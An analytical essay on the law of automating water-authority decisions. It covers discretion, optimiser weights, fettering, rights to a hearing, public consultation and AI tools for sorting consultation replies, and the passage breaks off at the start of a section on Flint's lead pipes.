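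Machine learning makes the connection harder to show. If an authority trains a model on ten years of past discharge permit decisions, the head of the authority can approve the model without being able to foresee which applications it will refuse or why. The model may also have learned, without anyone noticing, to rely on something irrelevant under the statute, such as the applicant's district. According to the notes, this is a reason for stricter conditions, not for a complete ban. The authority must understand the system and its training data well enough to make an informed prediction of its results, and must document a period of testing. The system should not normally keep changing itself in use, and if the law changes, an official must approve the adapted system again after further tests.

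These conditions are sensible, but they don't fully connect each decision to the authority's will. If a model gives the right result in 98 of 100 test cases, it is hard to say that the authority willed the other two results. A defender could answer that the authority can't predict every decision of a new employee either, and that the court had already stopped looking for a will behind each case. That is fair up to a point, but an employee can usually say afterwards what she took into account, and her superior can correct her before the next case.

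An optimiser falls between a fixed rule and a learned model. People choose its objective weights and can repeat the calculation, but they often cannot tell from the weights which farm or district will lose water. To have a determining influence, the authority would probably need to see the results of different weights in realistic droughts before approving any. Whether setting weights can legally count as weighing interests is a separate question.

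The 1987 ruling concerns only what the constitution allows. Austria's general law on administrative procedure still requires a human to approve each written decision. The reform bill would change this requirement for suitable categories of case.

### Water companies with public powers

These rules would matter little in England and Wales if private water companies were simply businesses. *Fish Legal v Information Commissioner* (2013) is the starting point for deciding when they are also public authorities. An anglers' organisation had asked two companies about discharges and emergency overflows, and a resident of a Kent village had asked a third about sewer capacity. The companies said they were not public authorities and so did not have to answer under the rules on environmental information.

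The CJEU held that a private company can be a public authority under these rules if the law entrusts it with services of public interest and, to provide them, gives it powers beyond what ordinary private law allows. The companies could buy land compulsorily, make by-laws, impose hosepipe bans and, under strict conditions, cut off some customers. In 2015 a British tribunal applied the test and found that the companies were public authorities under these rules.

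The judgment is about access to information, so it doesn't turn everything a water company does into an exercise of public power, but its test is still a useful guide for automation. A water company needs a legal basis for letting software impose a hosepipe ban, because Parliament gave water companies that power, whereas any business is free to let software word its newsletter.

Some operators have even wider powers. The *Water NSW operating licence 2022–2024* conferred licensing and approval functions on WaterNSW, the state-owned corporation that supplies bulk water in New South Wales. An operator with these functions can decide what others may do with water, much like an environmental regulator. The NSW Ombudsman reminds state agencies that administrative law applies to their decisions whatever technology they use.

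A utility that buys its software may lose part of its decision-making power to the vendor without noticing, although using a contractor is not a problem in itself. Austria's highest administrative court accepted in 2006 that a contractor may enter the data and apply the rules on an authority's behalf. The British statute of 1998 allows a computer for which a contractor is responsible to make some decisions. In both countries, the contractor is supposed to apply rules set by somebody with authority.

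The vendor may set the rules instead of the utility. Drought software might by default treat a day without garden watering as a trivial harm and a low reservoir as a serious one. If the utility never examines that default, the vendor has decided how cautious the town should be. The vendor may also refuse to disclose its model. Sales names the protection of intellectual property as one reason such systems are opaque.

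Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes a related criticism of private firms that set rules for the public. They can adopt fair procedures and hear appeals, but this cannot give them public authorisation. Coglianese and Lehr's point that an algorithm has no interests is also somewhat weaker here, because a vendor that sells leak sensors has an interest in a model that recommends more of them.

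To keep a determining influence, a utility would at least have to choose the objective weights itself, record who approved them and test each new version before use. A contract that lets the vendor update a hosted model overnight would hardly meet the conditions in the Austrian notes. Small utilities may find this difficult because many lack the staff to check a model they did not build. They could share the work, since the Austrian notes already allow another competent authority to carry out the tests.

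### The case for letting machines decide

None of this shows that people make better decisions than machines, and Sales gives several reasons to think that they often don't. Software is faster, which helps people waiting for an answer, and cheaper, which saves public money. It can find patterns that people miss, and designers can make it record each step for later review. A program can also apply the same criteria to every case, unaffected by mood, whereas no official can compare a new case with every past one.

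A utility with thousands of applications for a social tariff could benefit from automating its decisions. If two households have the same income and the same number of children, it is hard to defend giving the discount to only one of them because different clerks handled their applications. Delay also harms people, especially those who cannot pay their next bill. If a program makes fewer mistakes than the staff, requiring a human decision means some households will wrongly lose money.

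By late 2026 the argument that AI is too crude for such work is no longer convincing. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, after about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. Sales thought in November 2025 that AI was not well suited to evaluative judgments, such as whether someone is of good character, but he limited this view to the technology of the time.

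His doubt may still be right for another reason. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A proof checker can confirm a mathematical result, and an auditor can confirm that a bill used the right rate. There is no comparable check on whether a town should protect its river or its market gardens in a dry summer. A machine can be called more accurate only if there is a correct answer to compare it with, so the case for machines is strongest in bound decisions, where the law fixes the outcome once the facts are known.

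Speed and consistency also do harm when the rule is wrong. The Australian system cancelled benefits quickly and treated all 1,009 people alike. If clerks had decided the cases, some might have made the same mistake, but others might not have.

The other reply concerns answerability. Abiri argues that people judge power by whether its holders have a right to it, which accuracy alone cannot establish. People want to know who made the rules, understand the reasons for a decision and be able to challenge it. Even a perfectly benevolent AI system could face a crisis of legitimacy if nobody accepted its authority.

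This reply is a weaker argument for excluding machines altogether than it first appears, because Abiri is describing what people accept, and that can change. He suggests publishing the rules, giving reasons in plain language and offering an impartial review. A household might well accept a program's refusal of a discount if the utility had published the income limit and staff would check the calculation on request. A farmer who loses his licence to take water from a river is less likely to be satisfied with the model's excellent record if nobody at the authority can tell him why his neighbour kept hers.

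## Weighing the public interest and what an optimiser leaves open

German law distinguishes quite clearly between cases where a water authority must refuse a permit and cases where it can choose, for example, to let one farmer keep taking water from a river and stop her neighbour. *Der Vorrang der öffentlichen Wasserversorgung* (Reinhardt, 2019), a legal opinion for the gas and water association DVGW, sets out section 12 of the Water Resources Act, which governs permits to use rivers, lakes and groundwater. The authority must refuse a permit if it expects harmful changes to the water that conditions could neither prevent nor offset, or if the project breaks other public law. Otherwise, it has what the Act calls management discretion to grant or refuse the permit.

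A mandatory refusal is a bound decision, so the authority has no choice once it knows the facts. Where the law gives discretion, two authorities could lawfully decide identical applications differently.

A margin of appreciation is room to judge whether the conditions in a rule are met, not to choose the outcome, with only partial review by the courts. Before refusing a permit under section 12, for example, someone has to judge whether a change to the water is both "harmful" and "to be expected". Reinhardt finds no such margin in the conditions for the *Bewilligung*, a stronger permit that is harder to revoke, so a court can decide for itself whether an applicant meets them.

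Courts are more restrained when they review an environmental screening, the preliminary check of whether a project needs a full environmental assessment. According to a Bavarian ruling reproduced in Landesanwaltschaft Bayern's *Wasserrecht* (2022), they examine only whether the authority followed the screening rules and whether its result is plausible given the reasons it gave. A court can therefore uphold a screening even if it would have decided differently.

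Before a program can apply a vague condition, someone has to define a word like "harmful" in measurable terms. Discretion is harder to automate, because the law allows several outcomes and no amount of data can make one of them the correct one.

The German parliament deliberately left this choice open. Prussia's water act of 1913 gave applicants an enforceable claim to use a body of water. As Reinhardt explains, the federal act of 1957 replaced that claim with one only to a decision free of errors in the use of discretion. Water consumption had grown twentyfold in half a century, and legislators wanted authorities to distribute water fairly and respond quickly to change. Better forecasts might reduce the need for quick responses, but authorities would still have to decide what a fair distribution is.

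### A well for Christmas trees

VG München's *Anspruch auf Erteilung einer beschränkten Erlaubnis zur Nutzung von Tiefengrundwasser* (2021), a judgment of Munich's administrative court, deals with both bound refusal and discretion. A man who grew Christmas trees on about 30 hectares wanted to spray them with some 30,000 cubic metres of groundwater a year to protect them from frost. He had notified the authorities that he would drill to 40 metres, but the well was about 47 metres deep, and most of its water had been underground for more than 60 years. The groundwater there also flows towards two wells that supply drinking water.

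The water management office, the expert agency in such cases, considered this use of deep groundwater normally inadmissible. But it was willing to accept the well on strict conditions, because the grower had no adequate source of shallow groundwater and a refusal seemed disproportionate. It saw little sense in making him buy tap water, since the supplier pumped from even deeper layers. The district office, which decides on permits, at first intended to follow this advice. Then the local drinking water association objected, and the district office refused the permit and ordered the grower to remove the well.

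The court upheld both the refusal and the removal order. It accepted that the water management office knows more about water than judges do, and that its opinions generally count for much more than those of private experts. An authority may still need to depart from such an opinion if it rests on wrong facts, contradicts itself or uses a method that does not fit the legal standard.

The problem in this case was that the office had started from the view that a refusal would be unreasonable, and had then looked for conditions that would make the well acceptable. In the court's view, fairness to the grower and his economic alternatives were not questions of water expertise, so the office's opinion on them deserved no special weight. The office had also failed to explain properly how its conditions would prevent contamination; keeping records about a well, for example, does not stop pollutants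 from entering it.

The court also divided a forecast into the event that matters, the probability required, and the method that links present facts to that event. The law determines the event and the required probability, which falls as the possible damage grows. For drinking water, even a low probability is enough. Experts contribute the facts and the method. The court reviewed the whole forecast without allowing the authority a margin of appreciation.

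A model could do much of the experts' work. It might estimate a 2% chance that a well will contaminate the drinking water within 20 years. Whether 2% is enough to refuse the permit is a legal question that depends on how strongly the law protects that water.

The judgment is about a human agency, but it suggests how an official might justify departing from a model's output. The official could argue that the sensor data is wrong, that the model gives inconsistent answers, or that its objective differs from the purpose of the statute. A model also lacks the agency's legal status, so its output should probably carry no more weight than the opinion of the expert who vouches for it.

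The most likely problem with an optimiser seems to be a mismatch of objectives. If it recommends granting a permit with a score of 0.71, it has already combined a forecast of contamination with a judgement about how much the grower's trees matter. The water management office combined the same two things. It would be safer for an authority to obtain the forecast separately and do the weighing itself.

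This analogy is limited because the district office departed from the advice to be more cautious, and the court's low threshold for harm to drinking water supported that choice. An official who wanted to grant a permit against a model's warning would probably need much stronger reasons.

The court then held, as a second and independent ground, that even if the law had not required a refusal, the district office had used its discretion lawfully. The grower reasonably argued that his well would spare the older water further down. The court replied that the office had discretion to prefer fewer wells, which create fewer dangers and are easier to supervise, even if that meant using more of the water that most deserved protection.

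An optimiser's result would have favoured the grower if it had been set to minimise the use of the deepest groundwater, and gone against him if it had been set to minimise the number of boreholes. The authority could lawfully pursue either objective, so more computing power or better geological data would not have shown which was right.

Bavaria's higher administrative court (VGH München) refused the grower leave to appeal in *Keine wasserrechtliche Erlaubnis zur Entnahme von Grundwasser zur Beregnung von Christbäumen* (2022). It relied only on the district office's discretion to refuse the permit and left open whether the law required a refusal, so it did not endorse the lower court's view on that point.

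### Legal minimums and the best plan

The same higher court had ruled two weeks earlier on an artificial lake for a garden show near Munich. The lake was to cover 7,375 square metres and be at most two metres deep, with a plastic lining and partly walled banks. The water management office approved it but strongly recommended making it deeper, because shallow water would heat up in summer. A conservation association argued that water and climate law required the most natural design possible.

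The court rejected this argument. Landesanwaltschaft Bayern, which represents the state of Bavaria in court, summarises the ruling as holding that section 12 strictly guarantees a minimum of protection and leaves any optimisation beyond it to the authority's planning discretion. The court ruled in interim proceedings after only a summary examination, but it relied on settled case law about how authorities must weigh interests.

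Under that case law, the authority must actually weigh the interests involved and include every interest that the circumstances require. It must not misjudge the importance of an interest or strike a balance out of proportion to the interests' objective weight. Within these limits, it may prefer one interest over another. In the lake case, the authority treated a more natural design as desirable but gave priority to the concept that won the garden show's design competition.

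This test is useful for checking an optimiser. If the objective has no term for an interest, such as protecting fish in a river, that interest has a weight of zero and the authority has left it out of the weighing, however carefully it chose the other weights. A weight that is far too small could also make the balance disproportionate, though courts have no numerical scale for measuring this. Many different sets of weights could satisfy the test.

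Poland's water supply act explicitly mentions optimisation. Article 1(1)(c) of *Ustawa o zbiorowym zaopatrzeniu w wodę i zbiorowym odprowadzaniu ścieków* (2001), in the text published by Kancelaria Sejmu, the office of the lower house of parliament, lists among the Act's subjects the principles for protecting users' interests, taking account of environmental protection and the "optimisation of costs". The provision does not state how to weigh low bills against clean rivers. Users' interests could be read as the main aim, since the other two only have to be taken into account, but this would not settle the trade-off because users want both.

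The Polish act is much firmer about drinking water. The water must be free of microorganisms, parasites and other substances in amounts that could endanger health. Measures to control risks must not, directly or indirectly, allow the water's present quality to get worse. In an optimiser, these rules should be constraints that every plan must meet, not terms in the score that a large enough saving could outweigh.

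The same applies in Germany, where the Federal Constitutional Court in 1981 gave the supply of clean drinking water "absolute priority" over other uses. Reinhardt thinks an authority can still permit other uses if they don't endanger the public supply, so the public supply doesn't take precedence in every conflict. He was writing for an association of water suppliers, which benefit from the priority, but he also reports unusual agreement among legal commentators about the priority.

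### Three plans for one town

Several plans often satisfy all the constraints. Suppose a seaside town can run and extend its sewers in three ways. An analyst scores each plan from 0 to 1 for the harm it causes through beach pollution, flooding and higher bills, so lower scores are better. The numbers are invented.

The optimiser multiplies each harm by its weight and adds up the results. With weights of 0.5 for beaches, 0.3 for flooding and 0.2 for bills, Plan A scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.43. The table shows the totals under three sets of weights, with the winner in bold.

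| Plan | Beach pollution | Flooding | Bills | Equal weights | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.50 | **0.43** | 0.58 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | **0.38** |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | **0.43** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Plan A has the cleanest beaches, B the least flooding and C the lowest bills, so no plan is worse than another on every count. The facts about the sewers are the same in each column and the optimiser makes no mistake, so the choice depends only on the weights.

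A small change in the weights can change which plan wins. The plan with the lower score wins, so with weights of 0.2 for bills, 0.38 for beaches and 0.42 for flooding, B beats A by 0.488 to 0.490. If 0.01 of the weight moves from flooding to beaches, A wins by 0.485 to 0.494. The choice between these plans matters greatly to someone whose cellar floods.

Equal weights can favour different options depending on how each score is scaled, so they are not neutral. Suppose a score of 1 for bills stands for an extra £100 a year. If the analyst had let it stand for £200, every bill score would be half as large. A would then be chosen under equal weights, with 0.40 against 0.42 for both B and C, even though household bills under each option would be the same as before.

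### Where the weights could come from

A utility could, for example, ask 1,000 residents to divide 100 points among beaches, flooding and bills, and use the averages as weights. This would be better than an engineer's guess and would give councillors evidence of what people care about. Public comment on proposed weights could serve a similar purpose.

But a survey cannot settle a close choice. If the averages came out at 38, 42 and 20, the town would build Plan B, but a shift of one point would change the choice to Plan A. A survey of 1,000 people could easily be off by that much. Someone also has to decide whom to ask. Visitors who swim at the beach don't pay the town's water bills. A few streets may suffer nearly all the flooding, and if most people live on a hill, the average will probably give flooding a low weight.

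The law may also exclude some public preferences from the weighing. VGH München holds that management discretion must follow water-management considerations alone, and that an authority need not grant a permit merely for economic reasons. In a district that depends on Christmas trees, residents surveyed might rank the growers' profits first. The authority could not simply adopt that ranking as its weighing, because an interest's legal importance isn't the same as its popularity.

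The weights could also come from past decisions. An analyst can look for the weights under which the plans an authority chose would have scored best. This approach has some legal support, since VG München accepts that a consistent and lawful practice is relevant to how an authority uses its discretion and can give an applicant a claim to the same treatment. Weights learned this way could help staff notice when they are about to treat similar applicants differently.

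However, an analyst can learn little from a single choice. If the town once preferred Plan A to the others, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would explain it, but so would 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Many decisions would narrow the range, if the authority was consistent and the analyst knew which alternatives it had considered.

Past decisions can also be wrong. The tree grower complained that the authority had allowed a similar well for a natural swimming pool. The court found that the pool apparently had no permit yet and in any case did not serve purely private interests. It added that unlawful permits for others would not have helped him, because nobody can demand that an authority repeat a mistake. A model trained on old permits would learn from the unlawful ones too unless someone removed them.

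Even lawful decisions go out of date. Reinhardt notes that the drafters of the 1957 act considered 30 years a foreseeable period in water management, an assumption that climate change has made increasingly doubtful. Weights that reproduce decisions made in a wet decade could be badly wrong in a dry one. Because the weights reflect the authority's past preferences, the authority still has to decide whether those preferences should continue to apply.

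Rules fixed in advance are the most promising source for the optimiser's weights. A council could debate, adopt and publish the weights before anyone knows which street or farm will lose. This makes favouritism harder and treatment consistent. If a statute allows the council to make such a rule and the rule fully determines the outcome, later decisions become bound decisions, which software can handle well.

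In that case, the council did the weighing when it chose the rule, and the optimiser did none. Because a council cannot foresee every case, many legal systems limit how rigid its rule may be.

### Policies that must leave room for exceptions

In English law and the systems derived from it, an authority with discretion may adopt a policy but must remain willing to consider departing from it. Refusing to consider exceptions is called fettering, and it can make a decision unlawful even if the policy is sensible. This is because the legislature gave the authority a choice in each case, and an authority that never looks beyond its policy has given up part of that choice.

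German law reaches a similar result in a different way. VGH München explains that internal guidelines may steer an authority's discretion. If a rule states that an authority "should" act under certain conditions, the authority must normally do so but may depart from the rule in unusual cases. Authorities must also take into account the principle in Bavaria's development programme that users should spare deep groundwater. The grower wanted the court to clarify how best to achieve that aim, but the court replied that this depended on the circumstances of each case.

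The weights in an optimiser's objective work much like a policy. Suppose drought software ranks farms by crop value and water use, and staff cannot change the ranking. A livestock farmer calls because her other well has just failed and her animals have nothing to drink. If the software has no field for this, the authority has probably fettered its discretion. The German ban on fully automating discretionary decisions avoids this particular problem, since a person must decide.

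Letting staff override the software is not enough if they never consider doing so. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials who receive algorithmic recommendations may stop exercising the discretion the law gives them. An official who follows every recommendation might still be acting lawfully, provided she has looked at each case and found nothing unusual.

If officials change the optimiser's weights whenever an applicant complains loudly enough, similar farms will get different amounts of water for no good reason. The authority could sensibly require officials to use the published weights in ordinary cases and to record the unusual fact that justified any departure. If the same fact keeps coming up, the authority should probably change the weights.

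### When only one lawful option remains

An applicant for a German water permit is usually entitled only to a decision without errors in the use of discretion. But if every decision except granting the permit would be unlawful, the applicant is entitled to the permit itself. German lawyers call this the reduction of discretion to zero, and the Munich Administrative Court (VG München) notes that such an entitlement will arise only rarely.

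Reinhardt reports two examples, both about which kind of permit a supplier should receive. In one, a court found that an authority had wrongly refused a supplier the stronger permit for its wells, because the authority had, for no apparent reason, disregarded the supplier's trust that it could keep using them securely. In the other, the authority had wrongly assumed that the public water supply would be safe without a particular spring. Reinhardt adds that an authority has less room to refuse a drinking water permit if there is no adequate alternative source, especially in a drought.

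An optimiser could be very useful here because it can check far more combinations of wells, reservoirs and pipelines than an official could by hand. If it searches all the available combinations and finds no way to supply a town without a particular spring, this is strong evidence that the authority must let the supplier use that spring. The evidence depends on the model's accuracy, and would be undermined if the model left out a connection to a neighbouring network.

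Scoring best does not make a plan the only lawful option. In the seaside town example, C scores best under equal weights, but A and B remain lawful. If a statute capped flooding harm at 0.5, A and C would be unlawful, and B would be the only lawful option whatever the weights.

### What an optimiser can supply and what it presupposes

An optimiser's most useful output is often the set of plans it finds before selecting the best one. Engineers may think of three ways to run a sewer network, while software can test thousands. Many of these will be dominated options, meaning that another plan is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. For instance, a plan with scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 causes more harm than C in every respect, so people can reject it without agreeing on weights.

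For the plans that remain, the software can show the trade-offs. Moving from C to A reduces harm to beaches by 0.4, but increases harm from flooding by 0.1 and from bills by 0.5. Councillors can argue about these trade-offs more easily than about abstract weights, especially if the analyst translates the scores back into days of bathing bans, flooded homes and pounds. The software can also show how much the weights would have to change before a different plan ranked first, so councillors know whether the choice is close.

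Reporting only the plan with the winning score leaves out this information, and it can leave out good plans too. Suppose the example also had a Plan E, with harms of 0.55 for beaches, 0.55 for flooding and 0.45 for bills. None of the other plans dominates it, and it avoids the severe harm that each of them does to somebody. Yet no set of weights would select it, because A, B or C always has a lower total. A council that wants to avoid severe harm to anyone could reasonably prefer E, but would never see it if the software reported only the winners of weighted sums.

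Adding up weighted harms is therefore a choice, since it means small gains for others can offset a large harm to one group. Someone must also decide beforehand which interests count, how to measure them, which limits are absolute and which plans to compare. In the lake case, the Bavarian court regarded a natural lake without concrete structures as a different project from the one that had won the competition, rather than a better version of it. An optimiser working from the competition brief would not have included the natural lake among the plans it compared.

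A more capable AI system, such as a large language model, could also help with these choices. It can read the statute and the objections, propose weights and argue for them, perhaps more persuasively than many officials. But it would then be judging whose harm matters more, and the authority could not defend that judgment as the result of a calculation.

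## Hearing the people affected

An authority can weigh only the interests it knows about, and it often learns of them from the people who stand to lose. A farmer about to lose his licence to take water from a river has a right to be heard about his own case. When an authority consults the public on a plan for the whole river basin, anyone can comment. In a few places, people can also vote on a proposal or veto it. After a hearing or a consultation, the authority may still go ahead against everyone's wishes if it has considered what they said, but it cannot go ahead after a veto.

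### The right to answer in one's own case

In a hearing, the authority tells the person affected what it intends to do and why, gives them time to answer, usually in writing rather than at a meeting, and considers the answer before deciding. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act generally requires this before any decision that interferes with someone's rights, and the person may comment on the facts relevant to the decision.

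An online form can deny people the right to be heard without anyone intending it. Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* compares how different legal systems would treat a hypothetical case that draws on a real Dutch one. A restaurant owner applies for a pandemic grant on a government platform, which shows her a refusal without reasons. She cannot correct her application or submit another, even if she only mistyped a number. Conticelli considers a refusal with neither reasons nor a hearing likely to be open to review. A water utility could easily make the same mistake with its application form for a social tariff.

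A German rule from 2017 deals with part of this problem. It requires authorities to consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the automated procedure would miss. For example, a program might calculate a household's sewage charge from its water meter. If a pipe burst in the garden and 200 cubic metres soaked into the lawn, the meter cannot show that this water never reached the sewer. Once the household reports the burst, the authority has to take it into account.

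The duty covers facts that could change the result, so it doesn't oblige anyone to consider the household's view that sewage charges are too high. It also leaves open how the household can submit its fact if the form has no place for it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer point out that German tax returns have a special section where taxpayers can ask for an official to look at their case, while the general act has no similar provision. Bavaria goes further by requiring its authorities to offer advice, information and hearings by non-digital means whenever they use a fully automated procedure, and to make the contact details easy to find.

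The 1976 exception that lets authorities skip the hearing for automated decisions is still in force. Under the two rules, the authority does not have to ask the household anything, but it must consider what the household volunteers. This protection is weak because few people know which facts a program ignores. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think the exception needs revising now that technology offers more opportunities to hear people. That seems right, since an authority that can send 50,000 bills automatically can also ask each household whether anything unusual happened that year.

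Some decisions affect people other than the applicant. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that scholars rule out automating any decision in which third parties must take part, as well as planning decisions that balance interests. Officials would therefore still decide on a permit for a well if the law gave neighbours a part in the procedure.

### What a fair consultation requires

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on public participation in environmental matters, sets its strictest participation rules for individual projects. Article 6 covers large projects, such as a sewage works with capacity for the equivalent of more than 150,000 people or a scheme that takes at least 10 million cubic metres of groundwater a year. The authority must involve the public early, while all options are open, and give the people concerned access to the relevant information. It must accept any comments that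 people consider relevant, take due account of the outcome of the consultation, and publish its decision with reasons.

Article 7 extends several of these duties to environmental plans and programmes, including the duties to involve the public early and to take due account of the outcome, but leaves the procedure largely to each state. Article 8, which covers general regulations, only obliges states to "strive" for effective participation. The public could therefore have weaker rights to participate in making a national rule on how software may allocate water in droughts than in a decision on a single large sewage works.

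The EU's Water Framework Directive requires authorities to renew river basin management plans every six years. Under Article 14, they must publish a work programme at least three years before the plan period begins, an overview of the main water problems at least two years before, and a draft plan at least one year before. People get at least six months to comment on each document, and they can ask for the background documents used to prepare the draft plan. If an optimiser helped to produce the draft, these would arguably include the objective weights and the plans the optimiser rejected.

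English courts use four tests to decide whether a consultation was fair. They are called the Gunning criteria, after a 1985 case about school closures in London. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the responses into account. The criteria apply even if the authority chose to consult when it did not have to.

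An authority may consult on a plan it already prefers, including one that an optimiser selected. But the plan is hardly at a formative stage if staff have fixed the weights and will not run the software again. People also need to know what the alternatives were. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court found a London council's consultation on council tax support unlawful because it had given the impression that there was no alternative to cutting the support. A utility that publishes only the plan its optimiser selected runs a similar risk. With fairly little effort, it could reduce that risk by rerunning the software with weights that respondents suggest and publishing the results.

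England has no general duty to consult. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *Policy Squared?*, explains that the duty can come from a statute, a clear promise, an established practice, or the conspicuous unfairness of not consulting. In September 2026, three ministers told their colleagues to consult formally only where a statute requires it, where not consulting would be conspicuously unfair, or where ministers see a good case for it. In their letter, *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (UK government, 2026), they also announced plans to repeal many statutory requirements. Kumar-Banerjee doubts that the proposals will narrow the duty much. The repeals could matter more to water customers, because Parliament can change a statute, which ministers cannot do by letter.

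### When residents can block a water rate

Under California's Proposition 218, which voters added to the state constitution in 1996, a public agency that wants to raise a water or sewer charge must write to the owner of every affected property. The notice must state the amount, how the agency calculated it, the reason for it and the date of a public hearing at least 45 days later. If owners of a majority of the properties protest in writing, the agency cannot impose the charge.

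In a district with 20,000 properties, it takes 10,001 protests to stop an increase. This veto is hard to use because an owner who throws the letter away in effect accepts the charge. Owners don't have to give a reason for their protest to be valid, so software could do much of the counting by matching each protest to a property and removing duplicates, with staff checking doubtful protests.

The agency must consider all protests at the hearing, even if they fall short of a majority. If the protest fails, the charge can still be unlawful, because the constitution also forbids charging a property more than its share of the cost of the service. Evidence from even one owner that the agency miscalculated that share is a better argument than 9,000 objections to paying more.

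### Software that sorts the replies

UK government departments run around 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 replies. The Incubator for AI, a government team, built a tool called Consult to sort the replies. Consult first identifies recurring themes in the replies to a question, and officials edit the list. A large language model then assigns each reply to one or more themes. Officials can see how often each theme occurs and open the original replies.

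Testers score Consult using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the software misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If a reviewer finds flooding, bills and beaches in a reply and Consult finds only flooding and bills, its precision is 1 because both of its themes are correct. Its recall is 2/3 because it found two of the three themes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 2 × 1 × (2/3) ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.8. The testers average this score over all the replies.

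Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, ran the first test of the AI tool Consult on a live consultation, about cosmetic procedures in Scotland, with six expert reviewers. The Independent Water Commission, which recommended abolishing Ofwat, then used Consult on its call for evidence. The figures for the Commission's use come from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. In a later and much larger test, on disability benefits, 125 people reviewed 87,738 replies to 17 questions, according to Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025).

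| Consultation | Consult against reviewers (F1) | Reviewers against each other (F1) | Replies with no corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 0.76 | 0.81, in an earlier test | 60% |
| Water regulation, England and Wales | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | – |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 | 73% |
| Disability benefits, campaign replies, first round | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 | – |
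| Disability benefits, campaign replies, second round | 0.86 | – | – |

On most of these figures, Consult agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. In the benefits test, its accuracy was almost the same for people with and without a disability.

But the comparison probably favours the software. In the Scottish and benefits tests, reviewers corrected labels that Consult had already assigned, so anyone who left a doubtful label alone counted as agreeing with it. If two reviewers each corrected a different 10% of the replies, each would agree with Consult on 90% of replies but with the other reviewer on only 80%, even if all their corrections were right. A fairer test would have people label replies without seeing the software's answer.

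The campaign replies, which came through a third-party website, are also a reason for caution. In the first round, Consult agreed poorly with the reviewers, and the reviewers agreed poorly with each other. In the second round, with a single reviewer, the score roughly doubled, which the Incubator for AI finds encouraging. If officials improved the themes between the rounds, as they did for the main replies, that could explain some of the rise. But a score that changes this much on the same kind of reply reflects the set-up of the test as much as the software.

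Consult was worst at identifying replies that raised themes missing from its list. In the Scottish test, it used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. When reviewers added "Other", they removed "No Reason Given" about a third of the time, so Consult had apparently labelled people who gave a reason as having given none. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes, and the reviewers later thought Consult's original, longer list had covered most of the missing themes. In the benefits test, reviewers found that 4.5% of replies, or about 3,200, raised something outside the list.

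### Considering an argument

The UK government says Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies to the water consultation in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed only 22 hours to check the results. But according to the Independent Water Commission (2025), only 1,769 of the 50,114 replies came to it directly. The other 48,345 came through four campaigns. Two of these did not follow its questionnaire, so staff considered their replies separately. Policy experts also read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups one by one, whereas a resident's answer on the online form may have done little more than add one to the count for a theme.

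Counting is good enough for finding out what respondents talk about most, but conscientious consideration requires the decision-maker to understand an argument and be willing to change course because of it. Suppose 9,000 people write that the river matters to them, and one writes that the planned sewage outfall lies just upstream of a spring that supplies twelve houses. That one reply might be grouped under "drinking water" and overlooked, yet if it is true, the plan may be unlawful. When the Incubator for AI checked whether Consult ranked themes correctly, it left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of replies. This makes sense for describing opinion, but the check doesn't show whether the tool would find the reply about the spring.

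A count can also mislead because the people who reply may not be typical of those affected. The commission's form had 73 questions, which may have put some people off. Of the 1,616 people who used it to give their first priority for the water system, 43% chose a better water environment, 9% chose limiting bill increases and 4% chose less flooding.

Some respondents may not be people. In a blog post, *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, the Swansea councillor Black (2026) quotes a newspaper report of a University of Edinburgh study of 118,756 replies to a UK consultation on vaping. The health department had identified 76% as fraudulent, and nearly all of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the valid replies, 79.6% supported the plans. Fake replies do much less damage when officials look for new facts and good arguments, because repeating an argument adds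 nothing to it. Officials could still miss a genuine reply among the fakes if nobody has time to look for it.

None of this bars AI from reading consultation replies. Ministers don't usually read them all, and have long relied on officials' summaries. The legal danger is that a summary omits an important argument, whether a person or AI wrote it. The OECD describes a project in which a government used AI to help summarise replies about regulating high-risk AI, but people still read every one. Having people read every reply is the safest approach, although it gives up much of the saving.

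If a utility receives too many replies for staff to read them all, software could group identical campaign letters and flag any reply that makes a factual claim about a particular place. Staff would read the flagged replies and a random sample of the rest, to see what the software misses. The 2025 tests did not measure how well language models do this sorting, and today's models may well be better at it than the ones tested. According to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*, Consult has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, and all central departments are due to get access from 2027. Before then, it would be worth planting a few test replies like the one about the spring and checking whether they reach the person who decides.

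### The lead pipes of Flint

In Flint, Michigan, residents objected to how a model decided whose pipes the city checked first. The city had switched its water supply to the Flint River in 2014 to save money, and lead levels in the drinking water rose. According to NRDC's *Flint Water Crisis*, officials repeatedly dismissed claims that the water was making people sick. The state and federal governments later directed more than $125 million to replacing service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water system, but the city's records of which lines contained lead were incomplete and often wrong.

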